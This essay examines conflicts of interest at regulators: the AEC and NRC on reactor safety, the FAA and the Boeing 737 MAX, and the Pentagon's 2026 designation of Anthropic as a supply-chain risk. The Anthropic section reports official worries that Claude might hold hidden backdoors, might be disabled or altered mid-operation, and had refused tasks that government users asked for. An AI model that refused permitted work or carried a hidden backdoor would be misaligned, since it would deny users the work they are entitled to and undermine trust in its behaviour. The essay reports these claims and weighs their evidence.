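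Congress asked for an update in 1964. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC had by then made it a priority to refute the first study, but the new estimates of harm were even worse, simply because reactors had become larger. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident, hoping to put the results in context. From the little operating experience available, the contractor could conclude only that there would be at most one major accident in every 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean two a year with 1,000 reactors running. Another method gave odds so favourable that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff thought both estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

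WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says that the update estimated that as many as 45,000 people could die, and that the AEC covered it up for eight years because it feared public opposition, until a freedom of information request forced its release in 1973. Wellock says that the update was unreleased but not secret, although he records that the AEC refused requests for it, including one from a US senator.

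The AEC had a respectable reason to withhold the 1965 figures, since a frightening estimate of deaths is misleading without an estimate of how likely they are. But it had published the 1957 figures with only a poll of experts to indicate that likelihood. By 1965 the figures were worse and more critics were ready to use them, and the AEC still decided whether anyone else should see them. An agency without a duty to promote reactors might have made the same choice, but outsiders would have had less reason to distrust it.

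### The hearings on emergency cooling

If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant, an emergency system is supposed to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. In the late 1960s the AEC came to depend heavily on this system, because experts had realised that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through the containment building. Then small-scale tests of emergency cooling went badly. The AEC issued interim safety criteria in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Critics demanded a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then running, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories also doubted the criteria.

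The AEC held public hearings to settle the matter for all plants at once. The hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The testimony showed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim criteria, and opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who rejected its position. The final rule made small but important changes to the criteria.

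Later research supported much of the AEC's technical confidence. In 1988 its successor let plants use more realistic cooling calculations, because experiments had shown that the old ones were very cautious. But at the time people had little reason to trust the AEC's assurances. Walker and Wellock think the AEC made its critics' charge of neglecting safety more believable by acting hastily to protect public confidence and the licensing schedule.

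By 1973 even members of the friendly oversight committee were interested in breaking up the agency. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon also wanted a body that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

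### A regulator that answers only for accidents

The obvious objection to the split is that it replaced one bias with another. Everyone will blame the NRC if it approves a reactor that melts down. If it turns down a safe reactor, a coal plant may run instead and its smoke may kill people, but nobody will trace those deaths to the NRC. In the earlier numerical example, an impartial decider restricted above a 10% chance of harm. A regulator that takes the full blame for an accident but bears only 20 of the 100 that the public loses from a restriction would restrict above 2%.

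President Trump made a version of this argument in the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). He noted that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that were later completed. Since 1978 the NRC had authorised only a fraction of that number, and only two of those had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for trying to shield Americans from the most remote risks without considering how its caution harmed them.

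The order also suggested a financial conflict, since the NRC charges applicants by the hour and collects more when a review is slow. This argument looks weaker, because Congress sets the NRC's budget and requires the agency to recover nearly all of it in fees. A long review therefore doesn't earn the NRC a profit, though it may help to justify jobs.

The reactor counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. The NRC had already been running for about three years by 1978, so the good period before 1978 includes its early work. The change in 1978 came when utilities stopped ordering plants. The NRC paused licensing after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when about half of a reactor's core melted, but it issued a full-power licence in August 1980 and more than 40 others over the next nine years. Most of those plants had received construction permits in the mid-1970s, and the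 NRC could have stopped many of them if it had been set on refusing licences.

But a lack of applications doesn't clear the NRC of blame either. Utilities may have stopped applying because demand for power was growing more slowly and borrowing was expensive, or because they expected years of costly review. Both probably contributed, and we can't separate their effects using licence counts alone.

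Excessive caution also predated the split. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the radiation that nuclear plants could release by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public and reduce support for its critics. Most specialists already thought the risk was small, and some protested against the change. So even a regulator with a duty to promote an industry may tighten the rules to protect its own reputation.

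### The attempt to correct the NRC

Congress tried to correct this bias with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. The NRC changed its mission statement in January 2025 to recognise its role in enabling the technology.

The executive order went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and one year to decide whether an existing reactor could keep running. It told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm, and to rewrite its regulations completely by 23 November 2026. In this work, the NRC was to be guided by a list of national policies, including an increase in nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Asking a regulator to consider what is lost when it refuses a reactor corrects the bias described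 above. But a growth target also gives the regulator a reason to approve a doubtful reactor, which was the AEC's problem in 1956.

The rewrite has fallen behind schedule. In March 2026, the NRC expected to publish 21 proposed rules by the end of July, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In May, the NRC (2026) reported that it had finished 5 of 27 planned rulemakings and published proposals for 7 more. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final rules on radiation protection and on reactor licensing and oversight for February 2027, and several others for the end of March. All of these dates fall after the order's deadline.

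Licensing has sped up. The NRC issued its first construction permit in decades for a commercial advanced reactor, renewed the licences of 18 reactors within a year and completed one renewal in under 12 months, its fastest ever. In November 2026 it published a final rule that sets strict deadlines for contested hearings. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the agency dropped plans to limit representation by non-lawyers and to make objectors argue their whole case before it agreed to hear them.

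Some of the changes undo safeguards that Congress added because of the AEC's conflict:

- In November 2026 the NRC published a rule confining the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956, to the reviews that the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the panel would no longer routinely review licence renewals or be able to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The panel's own chairman spoke in favour of it.
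- The House of Representatives voted the same month to drop the requirement for a hearing on certain nuclear applications when nobody affected asks for one, according to Keith (2026), in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*. Congress had made hearings compulsory in 1957.
- Another new rule lets applicants reuse safety data from reactors tested by the Energy and Defense Departments. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of promotion, so critics fear that the regulator will end up relying on the promoter's word. The NRC replied, as FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, that it will still review every application independently.

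Keeping that promise requires people who can do the work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the NRC had been losing its most senior and experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. The commissioners' position has also weakened. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and the NRC now submits its significant rules to the executive branch for review. Commissioners once had to fear only being blamed for an accident, but they may now also fear being dismissed for delay. It's too early to tell whether the two fears will balance each other or whether commissioners will respond mainly to the more immediate one.

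### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft design, so it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. These employees used to answer to the FAA individually. Under a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, which covered Boeing from 2009, the FAA authorised the company as a whole, and the company chose and managed the employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

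For the 737 MAX, Boeing proposed how it would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. The FAA decided which of these plans to review itself and left the rest to Boeing's unit. In March 2017, it certified the aircraft based on its own findings and the unit's. As with Gujarat's audits, the company being checked paid the checkers, but Boeing's checkers were also its employees, and nobody made random follow-up measurements.

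One new feature was software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot action and relied on a single external sensor. Boeing made it much more powerful during development, and some FAA staff who needed to know about the change did not. An international panel of regulators convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

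Delegation was not the only reason for this. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary also broadly defended the delegation system. But a regulator that does less of the checking itself has fewer chances to notice that a company has withheld information.

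### Letting the aircraft fly after the first crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which repeatedly forced the nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for an aircraft that keeps pitching down, but the order did not name MCAS.

On 3 December, FAA engineers completed a standard risk analysis. They estimated that if Boeing never corrected the software, a fleet they expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying because it judged that the warning to pilots was enough protection for the few months Boeing needed to fix the software.

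The risk over those few months was much smaller than the estimate for the fleet's lifetime. As an illustration, and not the FAA's own calculation, if each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, fifteen crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 were in service, so waiting eight months would carry roughly a 2.4% chance of another crash. Some officials might defend accepting that risk rather than grounding a whole fleet.

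For their estimate, the engineers assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly when MCAS went wrong. Similar confidence in pilots had supported the original certification, and the Lion Air crash had just given the FAA a reason to doubt it. That crash came after only about 17 months of service, with a much smaller fleet, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years, though a single crash can be bad luck. A reviewer who had not approved the aircraft might have questioned the assumption about pilots before relying on it again.

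### Four days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. The airline, which the Ethiopian state owns, grounded its other MAX aircraft that day. China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March, and the European Union's did so on 12 March. The same day, the FAA said that it had found no basis for a grounding and that no other regulator had given it data that would justify one. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, when President Trump announced the decision. The press reported that Boeing's chief executive had called Trump the day before to vouch for the aircraft.

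The FAA said in its defence that it acts on data and had been waiting for some. On 13 March, refined satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site showed that the flight had behaved much like Lion Air's. Canada, which had also held out, grounded the aircraft the same day and cited the satellite data too, which supports the FAA's account.

The other regulators had no better evidence than the FAA when they grounded the MAX on 11 and 12 March. They acted because two new planes of the same type had crashed within five months and nobody could yet explain the second crash. The FAA wanted evidence of a link between the crashes before grounding the plane, while China and the EU wanted evidence that there was no link before letting it fly. The FAA's approach suits an agency that trusts its own certificate. The others had mostly relied on that certificate and had less of their own work to defend,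 but they had possible conflicts too. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, is based in Europe, and China was developing a competing airliner during a trade dispute with the United States. None of this shows that any of these regulators acted in bad faith.

Stephen Dickson took over the FAA in August 2019. That December, he told Congress that the result of letting the MAX keep flying after the first crash had obviously not been satisfactory. This was probably easier for him to say because he had not made the decision himself.

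### The House inquiry and the 2020 law

The House Transportation Committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Two of the investigation's five main themes concern conflicts of interest: the divided position of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over how the FAA supervised it (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). This suggests that delegating work was not the only source of the FAA's bias.

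The committee also had a stake in the matter. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, as WHYY noted in *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, and Congress had encouraged the delegation they were criticising. A law passed in early October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, pressed the FAA to use delegation more fully.

Congress changed direction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside a manufacturer, and managers who put improper pressure on them face fines. The FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings about a critical design feature. The Act protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. But Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA still could not do all the work itself.

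### A separate investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA, determines the official cause of American air accidents. The board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, the same year it split the AEC, reasoning that investigators may have to criticise the government's own rules and inspectors, which is difficult for a body in the same department. FAA staff can help with an investigation but may not take part in deciding the probable cause.

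The board has used this freedom to criticize the FAA. The two MAX crashes happened abroad, so Indonesia and Ethiopia led those investigations, but the NTSB took part and published its own recommendations in September 2019. It told the FAA that the pilots had not responded to a confusing set of alarms in the way the aircraft's safety assessment assumed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, and in 2025 the NTSB found that the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing had contributed to the accident.

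The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. This limits its influence, but it also means the board has no certificates or orders of its own to defend when it investigates the next crash. The board is still not fully independent, since its investigators depend on manufacturers for technical help and President Trump removed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Separating promotion from regulation, as Congress did with the AEC, would not have helped much with the MAX. Congress had already removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in 1996, and the FAA still hesitated in 2018 and 2019. To ground the MAX, the FAA had to question its own approval of the plane, and it had less first-hand knowledge to do this with because it had delegated so much of the checking. A separate investigator helps with this problem, but only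 after an accident. When a regulator is too cautious, there is no accident to investigate, and the United States has no equivalent of the NTSB to review whether the NRC was right about reactors that were never built.

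## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

The AEC and the FAA were regulators with a stake in technologies they had promoted or approved. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a different kind of stake as a customer of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When negotiations over terms stalled, the department declared Anthropic a risk to national security and excluded Claude from military work. Two federal courts have since reviewed that decision, and they disagree about why the department made it.

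### A negotiation with a deadline

Most of the history comes from the undisputed facts that Judge Rita Lin listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

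In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

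Amodei negotiated mainly by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Both sides also made their case in public. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

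The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

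Michael then wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

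### What the Pentagon said was dangerous

Judge Lin found that Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation she reviewed. In the other case, the appeals court also took the Pentagon's reasons largely from it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a blog's detailed account of the opinion. The Pentagon's case, as officials and the two courts describe it, had five parts:

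- Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it felt that its limits had been crossed. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic added data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.
- He argued that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans.
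- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified this as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. For Michael, the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.
- Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing tasks government users had asked for, as MeriTalk reported from the appeals court's opinion.
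- Michael also complained that Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" through the press.

The worry about reliability is serious, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

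The evidence undercut some of the government's other claims. Two Anthropic executives told Judge Lin that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. Both worked for the company that stood to gain, but the government offered no evidence against their statements. It stopped defending the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the operation abroad. The refusals Lin discusses occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one built for national security work.

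Lin described Anthropic's two bans as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. Both statements can be true because Anthropic has no control over the copy of the model already installed but decides how to train its replacement. The Pentagon can test the replacement and reject it, though no set of tests covers every situation that might arise in a war.

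### The negotiator's memorandum

Michael's position gave him a clear structural conflict of interest, separate from the question of whether his shareholdings created a financial one. He had spent three months trying to get Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's clause, and he then assessed whether the company's refusal made it dangerous. Before he finished, his superior had announced the conclusion and called it final.

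The test in *Tumey* is whether a position would tempt an ordinary person to decide on too little proof, and this one probably would. Michael may still have been sincere. In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, people affiliated with one side came to believe their own slanted assessments. Someone who has just lost an argument with a supplier may likewise sincerely believe that the supplier is untrustworthy.

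Pentagon regulations under one of the two statutes involved call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, which would have put the question to someone other than Michael, the negotiator. But Michael knew more than anyone else in the department about what Anthropic had said in the talks. This is the trade-off between expertise and neutrality that Vermeule describes. Michael could have supplied his knowledge as a witness and left the assessment to a colleague.

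Anthropic does not appear to have argued that either man should have recused himself. Of the five counts Judge Lin lists in Anthropic's complaint, the one on due process concerns the lack of notice and of a chance to respond. Anthropic made similar claims in the Washington appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bias would have been difficult to argue, because *Withrow* allows the same body to investigate and adjudicate, and the strict rules on impartiality developed around trials and licence hearings, not purchasing.

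Anthropic alleged retaliation for its public statements instead. That claim obliges a court to decide why officials acted, an inquiry that *Tumey*'s test avoids.

### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March, in California and in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1049).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
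|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Final words of the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Set aside, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Breach of due process | Yes | No |

Both lists begin with sabotage and the malicious introduction of an unwanted function. Judge Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts by hostile parties, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

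CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" in its neutral sense of skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it and denies those tasks to the customer, whatever the developer's reasons. Katsas said he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's reasons were noble. When Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch", he replied that the company shapes each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

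Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" here covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because a general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the specific items before it. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The rulings do not contradict each other on the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

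### Why the Pentagon acted

The rulings conflict on retaliation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for what the government did. The two bans had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, the private talks had stayed respectful, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news. Trump and Hegseth then attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their announcements. Michael also wrote that the company's public conduct had helped turn a manageable negotiation into an unacceptable threat.

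The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly, and that officials angry about speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought the continued talks showed instead that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public stance while still hoping for a deal.

The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the panel had already said in April that the refusal prompted the action. According to the National Law Review, the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon had kept trying to do business with the company after Amodei published articles calling for limits.

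The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the term or to his criticism of it, because both came in the same public statement on 26 February. Anthropic had advocated for years without being punished, which is good evidence that the Pentagon did not object to its general views on regulation. It is weaker evidence about whether the Pentagon objected to public criticism of its own negotiating position, because that criticism was new. On that question, the complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum support Lin's reading. She would have had much less evidence if the memorandum had discussed only contract terms and software.

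The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on any commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision. The government could have had a business reason for the exclusion and a punitive reason for the other two actions, although neither court put it that way.

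### Asking the same official again

Judge Lin held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before acting. The company could easily have corrected the mistake about backdoor access. She found that the government had shown no emergency that justified skipping notice and a reply, since the Pentagon itself controls when any new version of Claude goes into use.

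The D.C. Circuit held that the need to act quickly justified notifying Anthropic after the Pentagon had acted. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on 3 June. The majority also treated any failure to give earlier notice as harmless. Katsas wrote that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could no longer show that a chance to respond sooner would have helped.

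This reasoning depends on how much one can learn from an official's refusal to reverse himself. If an independent reviewer had rejected Anthropic's arguments, it would be fair to infer that they would also have failed in February. But Anthropic had to make them to the man who had declared the result final before the formal process began. By June, reversing himself would have meant admitting a public mistake in a dispute he had described as a test of who commands the military. The experiments on escalation of commitment give some reason to expect him to resist, although their results are mixed. He may also have had good reasons to reject the arguments.

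In *Ward*, the Supreme Court held that a later fair trial does not excuse a biased first one. Anthropic's second hearing was before the same decision-maker who had made the first decision, so it was a weaker safeguard than the later trial in *Ward*. The comparison is limited because *Ward* concerned a criminal conviction, while the Pentagon was choosing what to buy.

### How far the courts deferred

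Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, because officials have information and experience that courts lack, and because a mistaken judicial order could get people killed. The D.C. Circuit relied on this deference from the beginning, when it refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It conceded that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but described the company's interests as mainly financial. It weighed them against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital technology "during an active military conflict" (the United States was then at war with Iran).

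At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Their September opinion called for "more deference" when a decision involves assessing national security. The judges still interpreted the statute themselves and found "ample support" in the record, so they did not leave the matter entirely to the Pentagon.

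Judge Lin accepted that she also owed the government deference, but she thought no amount of deference could justify upholding a finding with no stated basis. She added that the government's own conduct did not fit the finding. Officials had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, and in April they had discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive settings. She thought they were unlikely to have done either if they feared sabotage. When she asked at oral argument whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

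When a court defers to an official, it relies on that official's judgement, so a conflict of interest becomes more serious. The usual justification for deference is expertise, but in this case the expert assessment contained a central technical claim that the government later gave up. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion without needing that claim, relying on a fact Anthropic could not deny, that it trains its own models and chooses what they will refuse.

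Bloomberg Government also noted that Trump had appointed both judges in the majority. President Biden appointed Lin. Federal judges serve for life, and they don't have to recuse themselves merely because the president who appointed them has an interest in the case. If they did, few could hear a major case against the administration that appointed them.

### A buyer's choice or a finding of danger

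Nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon is free to stop buying Claude. Lin said so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The question is why the Pentagon needed to call Anthropic a security risk in order to stop buying Claude.

One argument for going further than ending the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic is that this would not have removed Claude, which the Pentagon also gets inside its contractors' products. In court the government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, that existing rules already seemed to address risky subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why milder measures would fail. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of slowly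 investigating every use of Claude by every contractor.

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, criticised Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. His point about reliability is fair, but it supports only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. It doesn't explain why agencies with no national security role had to drop Claude, or why Hegseth barred contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that the restriction on contractors had no statutory basis.

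The other reading is that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a danger because negotiations had failed. The best evidence is Hegseth's deadline, since whether a product is dangerous does not usually depend on whether its maker signs a contract. He offered to drop the designation if Anthropic agreed by five o'clock on a Friday, and Michael was still hoping for a signature after the designation was official.

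The Pentagon has a partial answer, which is that a supplier that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to train its own limits into the next version, so its willingness to sign is evidence of how the model will behave. This addresses the fear that Claude might refuse a task but not the fear of sabotage, because an official who suspected a company of planning to sabotage its software would not be close to a deal with it. In California, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If so, a signed contract would not have removed that risk.

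The Pentagon had a reasonable case for finding another supplier, but a much weaker one for treating Anthropic as an enemy. Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, no longer requires officials to distinguish between the two. The National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay could be said to "deny" the government its product, and one that can send out updates could be said to "manipulate" that product. If almost any supplier can meet the definition, the main safeguard is the official's judgement about which to designate.

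That official has a reason to designate a supplier apart from any danger it poses. Judge Lin inferred that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for other AI companies and contractors. Whether or not she was right about the motive, a public designation makes the next supplier less likely to refuse a contract term, and the buyer gains from that even if the first supplier was harmless. In the earlier numerical example, a private gain of this kind lowered the official's threshold.

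Anthropic also had a great deal at stake. It told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and its two bans are part of how it presents itself to customers and staff. Those interests are a reason to check its account of its own technology, but they don't justify leaving that check to its opponent in the negotiation.

### Rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also challenged the finding that the lack of earlier notice was harmless, and said the judges had overlooked straightforward evidence of retaliation. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back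 Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request a week later.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The parties had evidently not settled by then. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

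While both decisions stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government from the February orders. It did not concern the export-control order the government issued to the company in June.

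## Officials and governments with money in AI companies

Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum on Anthropic, had owned shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic. He sold them seven weeks before the Pentagon acted. American criminal law covers financial conflicts like this one, but not the structural conflict that arises when a negotiator later assesses the other side.

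### The criminal conflict statute

Section 208 of title 18, which Congress passed in 1962, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in government business that affects their own finances. The maximum penalty is one year in prison, or five if the violation was wilful. Prosecutors do not have to show that the official's judgement was wrong or that the public lost anything. Under the text in the United States Code's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) and the regulations that apply it, they have to establish four things:

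- The official took part "personally and substantially". Giving advice or a recommendation can be enough, and so can closely supervising the person who does the work.
- The business was a "particular matter", such as a contract, a claim or an accusation. A rule for one industry can also qualify, but a broad policy affecting the whole economy does not.
- The official knew of a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an organisation the official helps to run all count. So do those of any company with which the official is negotiating for a job.
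- The matter would have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. An archived government explanation, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, describes this as a close causal link. The effect can be small.

Officials with such an interest can recuse themselves or sell the asset (divestiture). The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) describes two other options, an exemption by regulation or an individual waiver. One exemption lets officials keep up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies involved. It does not cover shares in private companies, which until recently included most of the leading AI developers.

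An official who needs a waiver must get it before taking part. The person responsible for the official's appointment must determine in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of the official's work. That person usually wants the appointee to be able to do the job, and so has a stake in granting the waiver.

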